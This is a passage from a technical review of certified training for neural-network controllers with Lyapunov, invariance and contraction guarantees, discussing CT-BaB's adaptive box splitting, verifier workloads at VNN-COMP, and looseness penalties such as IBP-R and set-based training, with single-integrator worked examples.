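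The single integrator with an adjustable gain shows how the certified term affects a controller. Let u = −kx, V = x² and κ = 0.1, and take the box from 0.5 to 0.7, with ρ large enough that the whole box lies in S. As before, D = V(x′) − 0.9V(x), which must not be positive.

At k = 1 the condition holds at every state, so a loss at individual states has no gradient. Intervals give a different picture. The command lies between −0.7 and −0.5, so x′ lies between 0.43 and 0.65, V(x′) is at most 0.4225 and V(x) is at least 0.25. The bound on D is therefore

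0.4225 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1975

For a gain k of up to 10, the bound is (0.7 − 0.05k)² − 0.225. Its derivative at k = 1 is −0.065, so gradient descent raises k. The bound reaches zero at k ≈ 4.51, and at k = 5 it is −0.0225, which proves the box. At k = 5, interval bounds can prove boxes from a to b with ratios b/a of up to 1.449, compared with 1.049 at k = 1, so the verifier can cover the states from 0.01 to 1 with 13 boxes instead of 97.

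The bound fell by 0.22 in total. The true maximum of D in the box fell from −0.0225 to −0.1625, which accounts for 0.14 of the drop, and the looseness fell from 0.22 to 0.14, which accounts for the other 0.08. Almost two thirds of the improvement thus came from a controller that satisfies the condition by a wider margin, and the rest came from a tighter bound.

The table shows how the split depends on the kind of bound for the same box. The linear bounds use a chord for V(x′) and a midpoint tangent for V(x). The last two columns give the number of boxes that cover the states from 0.01 to 1.

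| Bounds | Bound, k = 1 | Bound, k = 5 | Looseness, k = 1 | Looseness, k = 5 | Boxes, k = 1 | Boxes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.1975 | −0.0225 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 97 | 13 |
| Linear, range of x′ from intervals | −0.0095 | −0.1335 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 11 | 7 |
| Linear, exact range of x′ | −0.0135 | −0.1535 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 10 | 5 |

If the range of x′ is exact, the linear bound is loose by 0.225(b − a)² at any gain, so the improvement comes entirely from the wider margin. If the range comes from intervals, the bound is loose by (0.225 + 0.1k)(b − a)², which grows with the gain, but the margin grows faster on this box. A controller trained against bounds can therefore be easier to verify even though its bounds are looser.

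The bound can also tighten without any change in the controller's behaviour. For example, if a controller computes its command −x as −3x + 2x, removing the redundant weights lowers the interval bound on D from 0.2511 to 0.1975.

Counterexample training can also widen the margin without certified bounds. Requiring V to fall by 75 per cent per step, for example, would also raise k to 5. But the certified loss has the advantage of adapting the margin to each box, widening it where the bound is loose and narrowing it where the bound is tight. A fixed κ applies everywhere, including in states where a limited motor cannot make V fall that fast.

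### The price in control effort

At k = 5 the controller issues commands five times as large as at k = 1 in the same state. The system also settles faster, so the larger commands last for fewer steps, but the sum of squared commands along a trajectory is still about 6.3 times as large. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if speed is valuable, but the designer did not ask for it, and the gain rose because the bound was loose.

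The CT-BaB loss does not penalise control effort, whereas LQR explicitly trades off the size of the commands against the deviation from the equilibrium. A high gain also amplifies errors in the measured state, which the proofs for state feedback do not account for. Neither large commands nor amplified measurement errors would show up in the verification time or the size of the certified ROA.

Clamping the command limits the control effort, and so limits how far gradient training can improve the bound. If the motor can deliver at most 1 in either direction, the command is −1 throughout the box from 0.5 to 0.7 once the gain k reaches 2. Beyond that, the interval bound stays at 0.135 and its gradient with respect to k is zero. The condition holds with room to spare at every state, but further training of k cannot prove it on this box. Splitting the box into three narrower ones is enough to prove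 it without changing the controller.

### Starting from random weights

Shi and colleagues state in the first version of their paper that they trained all their models from random weights. The states in the ROA term are drawn at random, so that term doesn't require an LQR controller either. This would make the method easier to apply to a new system.

All five models in the first version (two for the pendulum, two for path tracking and one for the quadrotor) passed verification, so training from random weights can work on these systems. It is less clear whether certified bounds are the reason. Testing that would require several runs of counterexample training from the same random weights and under the same formulation. Li and colleagues' failed runs with CEGIS alone don't settle the question, because they worked in continuous time and with much larger regions. The 2026 version no longer makes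 the claim explicitly.

The single integrator gives one reason to expect the claim to hold if the boxes are small. On the box from 0.5 to 0.7, the gradient of the interval bound raises the gain k from any starting value below 10. This helps even when k starts out negative and the controller drives the system away from the equilibrium.

Bounds on wide boxes guide training less well. On the box from 0.5 to 1, with linear bounds that take the range of x′ from intervals, the bound is lowest at k = 5, where it is still positive, at about 0.019. Raising the gain above that widens the margin but loosens the bound by more. Since these bounds can't verify the whole box at any gain, training has to split it into smaller boxes.

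## How can training prepare for a verifier that splits the state space?

A certified bound over the whole region of interest is useless as a loss because no realistic controller can reduce it to zero, even one that satisfies the Lyapunov condition. For the single integrator with V = x² and κ = 0.1, the linear bound on D = V(x′) − 0.9V(x) over the interval from −1 to 1 is (1 − 0.1k)², where k is the controller's gain. The Lyapunov condition holds once k reaches about 0.513, but the bound reaches zero only at k = 10, where the system comes to rest in a single step.

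A grid of small, equal boxes gives useful bounds but uses far more boxes than necessary. With k = 1 and intermediate ranges from intervals, linear bounds can verify a box that starts at a distance a from the equilibrium only if the box is at most 0.526a wide. A uniform grid must make every box as narrow as the innermost one, so it needs 189 boxes to cover the states from 0.01 to 1. If each box is as wide as the bounds allow, 11 are enough.

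The waste grows quickly with dimension. Suppose d copies of the integrator run side by side and V is the sum of the squares. The relaxation errors of the coordinates add up, so near the axes the largest provable width falls to 0.526a/√d, where a is now the distance along the axis. The table shows roughly how many boxes cover every state whose largest coordinate magnitude is between 0.01 and 1. In the last column, the boxes halve in width each time the distance from the equilibrium halves.

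| Dimensions | Equal boxes | Boxes that shrink towards the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10⁵ | 800 |
| 4 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| 6 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 8 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10¹¹ |

Adapting the widths saves an enormous number of boxes, but the number still grows several hundredfold or more with every two dimensions.

Nobody knows in advance which boxes will be hard to verify, because that depends on the controller's trained weights. Shi and colleagues therefore let CT-BaB choose the splits during training.

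### The splitting procedure

CT-BaB starts from a coarse grid and refines it where the bounds fail:

1. Choose a maximum side length l and cut side i of the region into m_i = ⌈(hi_i − lo_i)/l⌉ equal segments, where the brackets mean rounding up. The m_1 × … × m_d boxes form the initial dataset. Shi and colleagues choose l so that their number is close to the batch size of 30,000.
2. Train on batches of boxes. After the first 100 steps, also pick out every box in a batch whose certified bound is above zero.
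3. For each of these boxes and each coordinate j, cut the box in half along j, compute the training loss on both halves and add the two losses.
4. Keep the cut with the lowest sum, and replace the box in the dataset with its two halves.
5. Continue until training ends or the dataset reaches a size limit, which never happened in the experiments.

The trial cuts in step 3 matter when the coordinates have different effects on V. For example, for two integrators with V = x² + 25y² and a box with x from 1 to 1.6 and y from 0 to 0.2, the bound on D is 0.352. Cutting x, the longer side, gives two halves whose bounds add up to 0.466. Cutting y gives a sum of 0.194, so the procedure cuts y, even though it is the shorter side.

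In d dimensions, each unproved box needs 2d trial bounds, or 16 when d is eight. If 6 per cent of the boxes in a batch are unproved, that averages about one trial bound per box in the batch. Shi and colleagues consider the effect on total training time mild, since a GPU can process all the trial cuts in parallel and most boxes need none later in training.

A box that passes the test may fail it later, because every update changes the weights and therefore the bounds on all boxes. Training can introduce a violation or a looser bound in a box that was already proved, so CT-BaB keeps proved boxes in the dataset and splits them if they fail again. It never merges the halves, so splits made for a poor early controller remain after the controller has improved.

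A larger dataset also means less training on each box. The state-feedback quadrotor ends with 29 million boxes, which fill 967 batches. Training runs for at most 15,000 steps, so the average box in a dataset of this size could appear in only about 15 batches.

### Where the cuts fall

In the first version of the paper, Shi and colleagues plotted the centres of the final boxes. For path tracking and for the pendulum with a strong motor, the boxes are concentrated near the equilibrium, as in the integrator example. The required decrease is a fixed fraction of V, so the margin for relaxation errors shrinks as V does.

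For the pendulum with a weak motor, the boxes crowd along the line where the angular velocity is zero, probably because the motor's torque limit is only 1.02 times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the rod. If the rod is horizontal and at rest, the motor can raise its angular velocity by only about 0.02 radians per second in one step. The state hardly moves, so V hardly falls, and even a small relaxation error can prevent the proof.

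For the quadrotor, most boxes have at least one coordinate close to zero. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the same pattern, but it is weaker evidence in six dimensions. If states were spread evenly over the region, 47 per cent would have at least one coordinate in the middle tenth of its range. V also need not be small when only one coordinate is zero.

### Training without adaptive cuts

In the first version, Shi and colleagues also tested whether the splitting procedure is necessary by training on the state-feedback quadrotor with two simpler alternatives. One was the fixed fine grid under which the sublevel set S collapsed. The other split unproved boxes during training but always cut the longest side. The fourth column leaves out boxes that the bounds place outside S.

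| Splitting | Final boxes | Proved | Proved, without boxes outside S | Volume of S | Full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut with the lowest loss | 34.1 million | 88.18% | 86.95% | 54.39 | yes |
| Fixed fine grid | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38.29% | 0.08 | no |
| Longest side | 20.5 million | 90.05% | 55.62% | 0.0095 | no |

With the full procedure, about 91 per cent of the boxes may contain states in S, where the Lyapunov condition has to hold. The share is about 22 per cent with longest-side cuts and less than 0.1 per cent with the fixed grid. The fixed grid had almost twice as many boxes as the full procedure, so a lack of boxes did not cause its failure.

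Adaptive splitting clearly helped here, but the experiment covers one system and reports one result per variant. Cutting the longest side is also a weak baseline, because which side is longest depends on the units of each coordinate. Dividing each side by the width of the region in that coordinate would fix this. The verifier's rule that multiplies each side by the slope of the linear bound would be a stronger baseline and would need no trial cuts. Shi and colleagues tested neither alternative, so it is unclear whether the trial cuts are worth the extra computation.

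### Handing the boxes to the verifier

Training leaves some boxes unproved, so alpha,beta-CROWN has to finish the proof. By default, it starts again from the whole region and makes its own splits. Shi and colleagues modified it to use the final training boxes as its starting partition.

Loading the boxes changes the order of the verifier's work but not the controller, V or the condition. As long as the boxes cover the whole region, a false condition cannot pass, though a bad partition can slow the proof.

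The published box counts raise a doubt about that coverage. The pendulum's region is a square, so the formula for the initial grid must give a square number, but the dataset starts with 58,080 boxes, one fewer than 241². Path tracking starts with 40,400, one fewer than 201². In a grid with an odd number of segments per side, the middle box contains the equilibrium, so the code may leave that box out, much as Yang and colleagues' code leaves out a small hole. If it does, and the verifier receives only the training boxes, the proof does not cover the states in the missing box, and they would need a separate check.

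The table shows how the datasets grew in the 2026 version and how many boxes the verifier then visited. The last column gives the number of visited boxes divided by the number of training boxes still unproved. This ratio is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| System | Dimensions | Initial boxes | Final boxes | Proved without more splitting | Visited by the verifier | Visited per unproved box |
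|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 58,080 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 | – |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 58,080 | 2,286,676 | 99.91% | 14,196 | 7 |
| Path tracking, large limit | 2 | 40,400 | 596,100 | 98.4% | 60,079 | 6 |
| Path tracking, small limit | 2 | 40,400 | 1,325,095 | 99.6% | 78,144 | 15 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 12,480 | 3,795,905 | 99.95% | 17,940 | 9 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 19,200 | 3,411,802 | 99.7% | 134,187 | 13 |
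| PVTOL | 6 | 46,336 | 18,977,973 | 95.6% | 40,603,447 | 49 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 46,336 | 29,015,573 | 95.6% | 154,390,951 | 120 |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 44,032 | 20,448,758 | 94.0% | 2,745,392,253 | 2,200 |

The count of visited boxes probably leaves out those that pass as soon as the verifier loads them, since 12 is far below 68,686. The count for the lidar quadrotor must come from a run with loaded boxes, because the run that started from the whole region had not finished after 12 hours.

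The training partition must have helped mainly because its cuts were better than the verifier's own, unless the default run was slow for some other reason, such as memory management. Starting from that partition also saved the verifier from making those cuts itself, but this saving is too small to explain the difference. Cutting one box into 20.4 million pieces creates about 41 million boxes, including the intermediate ones, which is only 1.5 per cent of the 2.7 billion that the verifier visited anyway.

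Better cuts don't require certified training. One could freeze the weights of a controller trained on counterexamples, run the same splitting procedure on it and give the verifier the resulting boxes. So part of the gain from loading boxes may be available to any controller.

### The cost of more dimensions

The verifier's extra work on each unproved box grows roughly as the dimension alone would predict. Halving every side of a box once creates 6 boxes in two dimensions, 30 in four, 126 in six and 510 in eight, counting the intermediate ones. Most of the averages in the table are close to or below these numbers. The main exception is the lidar quadrotor, which has about four times as many boxes as its dimension predicts. Its observer and lidar model may also make the boxes harder to prove.

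Even large datasets cover a high-dimensional state space coarsely. The pendulum's initial grid has 241 segments per side. For the lidar quadrotor, 20.4 million boxes correspond to a uniform grid with only about eight segments per side, and 2.7 billion boxes to one with about 15. Doubling the resolution in every coordinate would multiply the number of boxes by 256.

The counts depend on more than dimension. Weakening the pendulum's motor raised the number of visited boxes from 12 to 14,196. Training settings also matter. In the first version, path tracking ended with 7.6 million boxes under the large steering limit and 0.22 million under the small one, but in the 2026 version the small limit needed more boxes than the large one. The size of the final dataset is therefore an unreliable measure of how hard a system is.

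To handle higher-dimensional systems, Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal activations during training, as verifiers already do for image classifiers. The number of possible splits would then depend on the network's size rather than on the number of state variables.

This would help little with the state-feedback quadrotor. Its controller has eight hidden neurons, which allow at most 256 combinations of signs, and its V is quadratic. Even with every sign fixed, the verifier would have to bound the sines, products and squares over the whole box. It would also have to split the input ranges of those operations, and alpha,beta-CROWN can already do this for general nonlinear functions.

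Splitting on a neuron's sign is harder in training than in verification because the weights keep changing. A box always contains the same states, but the set of states that make a given neuron positive changes with every update. The positive and negative cases still cover all states between them, but a subproblem that was hard at one step may be easy or even empty at the next. The dataset would need a way to drop such splits. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested the idea.

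Improvements to the verifier also reduce the computation needed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run competing verifiers on the same problems. In it, the alpha,beta-CROWN team describes a technique that cuts away the part of a box where no violation is possible and tightens the intermediate bounds on the rest. According to the team, it can reduce both the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half on Li and colleagues' Lyapunov functions. Halving every side of the boxes once more in eight dimensions would more than cancel that saving, because it would split each box into 256.

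### Are these controllers easy for other verifiers?

CT-BaB lowers the bounds computed by one library, auto_LiRPA, which alpha,beta-CROWN also uses, so other verifiers may benefit less. A wider margin in the Lyapunov condition helps any verifier, just as the higher gain from interval training also helped linear bounds in the single-integrator example. Tighter bounds are less certain to carry over, because the tightness may depend on how a method draws its bounding lines.

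The contest includes a suitable benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, which the alpha,beta-CROWN team proposed. Its controllers and Lyapunov functions come from CT-BaB. Each network has six inputs and 275 parameters. A small ReLU network replaces the equations of the planar quadrotor so that verifiers without support for sines can take part. As in Dai and colleagues' work, a proof then applies only to the approximate system. Each problem covers the states in a randomly chosen ring, where V lies between two thresholds c₁ and c₂. The rings leave out the equilibrium, where verification with bounds is hardest.

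Few other verifiers attempted the benchmark in 2025. It was in the extended track, which holds the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams voted for. Of the seven tools in Kaulen and colleagues' report, only alpha,beta-CROWN and PyRAT entered it, according to the teams' own descriptions. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, mainly uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes that keep track of linear dependence between variables. This leaves at most one independent tool to test whether the benefit carries over to other verifiers. The low participation doesn't show that the problems were hard, since a team may stay away for lack of interest or time.

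Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen tools took part the following year. Alpha,beta-CROWN won both tracks, with 2,344.0 points in the regular track and 600.0 in the extended one. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,278.6 and 574.0, and PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 and 478.0. These totals combine many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to control, so they do not show which tools solved the Lyapunov problems.

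The scoring limits what results on LSNC-ReLU can show about ease of verification. A tool earns ten points for a correct answer within the time limit, whether it takes a second or nearly the whole time. The tools also ran on different hardware. In 2025, PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU and alpha,beta-CROWN on one with a GPU.

Numerical tolerances are another complication, because a Lyapunov condition compares two nearly equal values of V. In 2025, the organisers scored the regular track twice, once with exact checks of reported violations and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They counted 2 of CORA's answers as wrong with exact checks and 20 with the tolerance. Since 2026, the input of a reported violation must lie exactly within the specified region. If the output violates the condition only up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the organisers no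 longer use that result to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

The benefit of CT-BaB may extend to verifiers other than alpha,beta-CROWN. Both reports find that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound, so CT-BaB trains for the kind of bound that the leading verifiers use. But other tools would not automatically receive the training boxes, and alpha,beta-CROWN itself failed to verify the lidar quadrotor within 12 hours without them. The contest's file format can describe an input region as a union of boxes, so users could supply a partition that way, although a file with 20 million boxes would be unwieldy.

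Certified training also doesn't guarantee easy problems for the verifier it most resembles. The 2026 contest included 60 image problems on networks trained with MTL-IBP. The benchmark's designers chose 18 of them from those that alpha,beta-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

LSNC-ReLU has no matching controllers trained on counterexamples, so we can't tell from its results whether CT-BaB made the problems easier. Even if every tool solved all of them, the reason could be the system, the small networks or the choice of rings.

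## What do penalties on loose bounds add?

A certified bound on a box can be positive because the controller violates the Lyapunov condition there or because the bound is loose. CT-BaB lowers the bound in either case. Other training losses target the looseness alone, or a quantity that usually accompanies it, such as the size of the weights. These losses can have opposite effects on a controller.

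### Bound, gap and proxy

For a single box, let M be the true maximum of the violation, b the certified bound and a the largest value that PGD finds, so that a ≤ M ≤ b. A training loss can include any of these terms:

- the bound, b
- the gap, b − a
- a proxy, such as ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights

Minimising b rewards any change that lowers the bound, whether it widens the controller's margin or tightens the bound. The gap, b − a, is the looseness b − M plus the amount M − a by which the search underestimates M. Minimising the gap also rewards a larger a, which means a worse violation. Treating a as a constant during training removes this reward, but makes the gradient the same as that of b. The proxy pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate, regardless of how much that weight affects the bound.

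The table shows the difference for the single integrator with u = −kx, V = x² and κ = 0.1. It gives interval bounds on D = V(x′) − 0.9V(x) over the box 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.7.

| Gain k | True maximum of D | Interval bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.216 |
| 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.237 | 0.227 |
| 0.513 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 1 | −0.0225 | 0.1975 | 0.220 |
| 5 | −0.1625 | −0.0225 | 0.140 |

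Minimising the bound raises k from every value in the table, and penalising the size of k lowers it. The gap is largest at k = 0.513, the value at which the condition begins to hold. A gap penalty raises k from any point above this value, which helps, but lowers k from any point below it. From k = 0.4, the penalty moves k to 0, where the gap is smaller but the violation is more than four times as large.

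A gap penalty works better with the violation function g than with D, because g is never negative inside the sublevel set. Once the condition holds on a box inside that set, M is zero and the gap equals the bound. The penalty therefore does harm only where violations remain, and training can avoid this harm by applying the penalty only to boxes where the search finds no violations. On those boxes, adding w times the gap to a loss that already contains the bound multiplies that part of the loss by 1 + w. A gap penalty would therefore add little to CT-BaB. Added to counterexample training, it would have much the same effect as CT-BaB's certified term.

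### Penalising each neuron's relaxation

The best-known looseness penalty comes from image classification. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, start from adversarial training and add a term that makes the ReLUs easier to bound. After a warm-up phase, their method, IBP-R, minimises

L(x_adv) + w Σ σ(−l_j) σ(u_j) + λ‖θ‖₁

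where l_j and u_j are the interval bounds on the input to neuron j. If the neuron is stable, the product is zero. If it is unstable, the product is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. For an input range from −1 to 1 the area is 0.5. Shifting the range to run from −0.5 to 1.5 reduces the area to 0.375, and narrowing it to run from −0.5 to 0.5 reduces it to 0.125.

IBP-R creates the margin separately, by running PGD over a ball with 1.6 to 2.1 times the radius that the verifier will later check. The network therefore learns to classify correctly well beyond the required region. De Palma and colleagues intended the trained network for a branch-and-bound verifier, which can split the neurons that remain unstable.

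The sum of areas is still a proxy, because it counts every neuron equally, even one that hardly affects the output. To choose which neuron to split during verification, De Palma and colleagues multiply the offset of each neuron's upper line, −lu/(u − l), by that neuron's influence on the output bound. This takes only one backward pass through the network. A training penalty weighted in the same way would be closer to the real looseness, but they did not test one.

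On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19 per cent standard and 61.97 per cent certified accuracy. COLT, an earlier method that trains the network layer by layer against zonotope bounds, reached 78.37 and 61.88 per cent but took more than three times as long to train. At ε = 8/255, IBP-R certified 27.87 per cent and COLT 28.73 per cent. Interval training by Shi, Wang and colleagues had already certified 34.42 per cent at this radius, on a network with about eight times as many parameters.

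All of these runs use the penalty, so their results don't isolate its effect from that of the wider search or the weight norm. De Palma and colleagues also tried dropping the penalty on images where PGD finds a misclassification, since no verifier can prove those images robust. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 51.43 to 52.74 per cent, while certified accuracy fell to 27.55 per cent. But this run also used a smaller search radius and twice the penalty weight, so the changes in accuracy may not be due only to dropping the penalty on those images.

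De Palma's later method, MTL-IBP, uses a certified loss term instead of a neuron penalty. It certified slightly more images at 2/255, though in separate experiments.

### The weight norm in control

In control, the closest widely used equivalent of a looseness penalty is the term c₂‖θ‖₁ in the loss of Yang and colleagues. They include it to make verification easier by indirectly lowering the networks' Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. They report no run without the term, so its effect on verification is unknown. CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, has no weight norms in its loss, but it differs from Yang's method in so many other ways that comparing the two can't isolate the term's effect.

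The penalty should help with redundant weights, such as those of a network that computes x as 3x − 2x.

The weight norm can fall without making anything easier to prove. In a leaky ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the function and all its bounds unchanged, but can change the norm a great deal. Similarly, with a quadratic Lyapunov function V and a negligible ε, dividing the matrix R by ten divides V and the threshold ρ by 100, but leaves the sublevel set and the looseness relative to V unchanged.

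The penalty can make verification harder because it can reduce the margin. Suppose counterexample training of the single integrator has stored one state, x = 0.7, and the gain is now k = 1. The violation loss is zero, so only the penalty c₂k has a gradient, and k falls. If c₂ is below about 0.093, k stops at 0.513, where any further drop would raise the violation loss by more than it lowers the penalty. At that gain the margin is zero, so no number of boxes is enough for a proof. If c₂ is above 0.098, k falls to zero and the controller does nothing.

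Requiring a faster decrease during training than in the proof prevents this. With κ = 0.19 in the training loss and a small c₂, k would stop at 1 instead, leaving the verifier a margin of 9 per cent of V. IBP-R's enlarged search region serves the same purpose.

### Penalising the size of output sets

A loss can also penalise the size of the output set that the verifier computes. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) does this for image classifiers, using zonotopes to represent the sets. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is its centre, G is a matrix and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. A linear layer with weights W and bias d maps this zonotope exactly to one with centre Wc + d and matrix WG. At each nonlinear neuron, the method replaces the activation function with a straight line and adds a column to G to cover the error.

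The loss combines the ordinary classification loss at the centre of the output set with the size of the set:

(1 − τ) L(c) + (τ/ε) ‖G‖_F / n

Here ‖G‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, n is the number of outputs, ε is the radius of the input ball and τ sets the balance. Gradient descent on the size term shrinks each column of G in proportion to its length, so the output set shrinks from all sides. Interval training instead follows the gradient of one worst-case output.

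Koller and colleagues measured the effect of this penalty separately on handwritten digits. They counted an image as verified only if a single zonotope pass proved it, without splitting.

| Penalty weight τ | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.87% | 89.40% |
| 0.01 | 98.74% | 93.45% |
| 0.1 | 97.57% | 94.03% |
| 0.2 | 97.17% | 93.70% |
| 0.3 | 96.59% | 88.91% |

The right weight therefore adds almost five points, but too large a weight removes that gain. Even with τ = 0, training differs from ordinary training because each unstable ReLU shifts the centre by half of its largest relaxation error, so the classification loss already depends on how loose the bounds are.

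On harder images the results are mixed. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, set-based training verified 37.79 per cent, more than interval training (36.83 per cent) but less than SABR (39.96 per cent), and its standard accuracy was clearly better than either's. On TinyImageNet it verified only 0.02 per cent, compared with 2.89 per cent for interval training.

Koller and colleagues also give a reason to doubt Lipschitz constants as a proxy for tight bounds. In their comparison of networks trained on handwritten digits, TRADES, an adversarial training method, produced the smallest Lipschitz constant, about 10⁸, but the largest output sets, with an average size of 276. Set-based training produced a constant of about 3 × 10¹² and sets of size 1.85. Constants this large are probably very loose upper limits, but researchers often can't compute tighter ones. The comparison shows that a lower constant need not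 mean tighter bounds, but it doesn't show that Yang's weight norm fails on small controllers.

A penalty's effect on a controller depends on which set it shrinks. On the box from 0.5 to 0.7, the single integrator's commands span 0.2k, so a penalty on that range favours k = 0. A nearly constant controller has tight bounds but barely responds to the state. The next states span 0.2(1 − 0.1k), so a penalty on their range favours k = 10, the gain that brings the system to rest in one step.

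Small sets of next states don't guarantee stability either. The controller u = 6 − 10x sends every state in the box to 0.6. The set of next states has size zero and the bound on x′ can be exact, but a system that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.6, which is farther from the equilibrium. This can happen because the penalty measures the distance between next states, while the Lyapunov condition depends on their distance from x*.

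Wendl, Koller, Ladner and Althoff extended set-based training to reinforcement learning to obtain controllers that are verifiably robust to disturbed inputs. This robustness alone doesn't prove that the system converges. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) comes closer to Lyapunov verification because it uses zonotopes to train and verify a certificate for a dynamical system at the same time. However, a barrier certificate proves that the system stays out of an unsafe region, not that it settles at an equilibrium.

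### Choosing the penalty weight

The best weight varies widely even within one method. De Palma and colleagues set the weight w to 0.0001 at ε = 2/255 and to 0.005 at ε = 8/255, and chose both values on the images used for evaluation.

Control has no standard accuracy whose drop would show the designer that the penalty is too strong. The penalty's strength can also depend on the scale of V. Doubling V and ρ doubles any gap measured in V but leaves the size of the command set unchanged, so the same penalty weight can be strong in one run and weak in another. Fixing ρ at 1, as CT-BaB does, removes this ambiguity.

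### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these works measures what a looseness penalty contributes to a Lyapunov proof. The simplest test would be to rerun Yang's released code with c₂ = 0 and count how many boxes the verifier needs.

A fuller experiment would start from the same counterexample training without a weight norm and add one change at a time:

- a larger κ in training than in verification, which widens the margin without using any bounds
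- the weight norm
- IBP-R's area penalty, computed on small boxes around the sampled states
- the gap penalty, on those of the boxes where PGD finds no violation

Testing each change at three strengths, plus the unmodified loss, from five random starting points each takes 65 runs. Shi and colleagues report that training and verifying one of Yang's state-feedback quadrotor controllers takes about 1.2 hours. At that rate, the experiment would take about 80 hours on that system if each run needed only one verification.

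Every run should use the same verifier and start it from the whole region of interest, because loading boxes from training would mix the benefit of better splits into the results. The thresholds ρ should give sublevel sets of equal volume, since a smaller set is usually easier to verify. The researchers should also report how fast each controller converges and how large its commands are.

The researchers could not tell why a penalty worked by counting boxes alone. They would also have to measure how loose the bounds are, by estimating the true maximum of V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x) on a fixed sample of small boxes, splitting each very finely, and subtracting it from the certified bound. If the penalised controllers need fewer boxes but their bounds are no tighter relative to V, the gain came from the margin, and a larger κ might have achieved it with less computation.

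## Does training against bounds work for other guarantees on controllers?

Researchers have also put certified bounds into the training loss to guarantee that the state stays inside a given region, or that trajectories draw closer together. This training produced controllers that could be verified on systems with up to 56 states. But both conditions are in some ways easier to bound than the Lyapunov condition, and neither study repeated its training without the bounds.

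### Staying inside a polytope

In continuous time, a set is invariant if the state never moves outwards at any point on its boundary. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) trains controllers to meet this condition on polytopes, which are regions with flat faces.

For each face i, they compute a certified bound v_i on the speed at which the state can move out through it. The bound combines CROWN's linear bounds on the controller with interval bounds on the derivatives of the physics. The loss is

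L = L_data + λ Σ σ(v_i + ε)

where σ is the ReLU, the sum runs over all faces and ε is a small margin. L_data is an optional loss for some other aim, such as imitating an LQR controller. Training stops once every v_i is zero or less, and at that point the proof is complete.

A box often can't be invariant. Take a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, so that ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, and let both coordinates range from −1 to 1. At the corner (1, 1), the position is increasing, so the state leaves the box whatever u is. Adding the constraint −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 cuts off that corner and the opposite one, and the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂ makes the resulting hexagon invariant.

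On the face x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at a rate of −2. Harapanahalli and Coogan's method treats x₁, x₂ and their sum as three variables y₁, y₂ and y₃, which gives many ways to write the same state. Their default formula gives a bound of −4/3 on the rate. Writing x₁ as y₃ − y₂ gives the exact rate of −2.

During training, gradient descent chooses the formula together with the controller's weights. The formula doesn't affect how the controller behaves, so it can help only by tightening the bound. Harapanahalli and Coogan say that this choice is crucial in practice, but they give no results without it.

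They tested the method on a segway with three states and an uncertainty of 2 per cent in each of 11 physical parameters. Training took 11.4 seconds, after 139 seconds of compilation. They compared this with *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which trains on sampled states and uses CROWN only after training, on small boxes that cover the boundary of the invariant set. *FI-ODE* took 2,758 seconds, but its invariant set had about a hundred times the volume.

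Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that their set is smaller because they fix the polytope in advance, while the other method shapes its set during training. They also bound each face as a whole, which is faster than covering a boundary with small boxes but gives looser bounds. Because the methods differ in several ways, the comparison can't show what the bounds in the loss contributed.

The larger test is a platoon of 4 to 28 vehicles, with two states per vehicle. Training took 6.9 seconds for 8 states and 1,040 seconds for 56. The time per training step grew 86-fold while the number of states grew sevenfold, which is steep but far from exponential. The method never splits faces, and their number grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

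The platoon is also an easy system for its size. All vehicles share one small network with six inputs, so each command depends on only a few states. The physics is almost linear as long as the commands stay well below their soft limit of 10. Invariance is also a weaker requirement than stability. It doesn't restrict how the vehicles move inside the polytope, so the proof only has to cover the boundary, where the state is far from the equilibrium and the margin need not shrink to zero.

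### Trajectories that approach each other

A system is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at a fixed rate. This distance need not be Euclidean. It can be defined by a contraction metric, a positive definite matrix M(x) that weights small displacements from the state x by direction.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller and a metric together. Their condition is that the matrix

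S = MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

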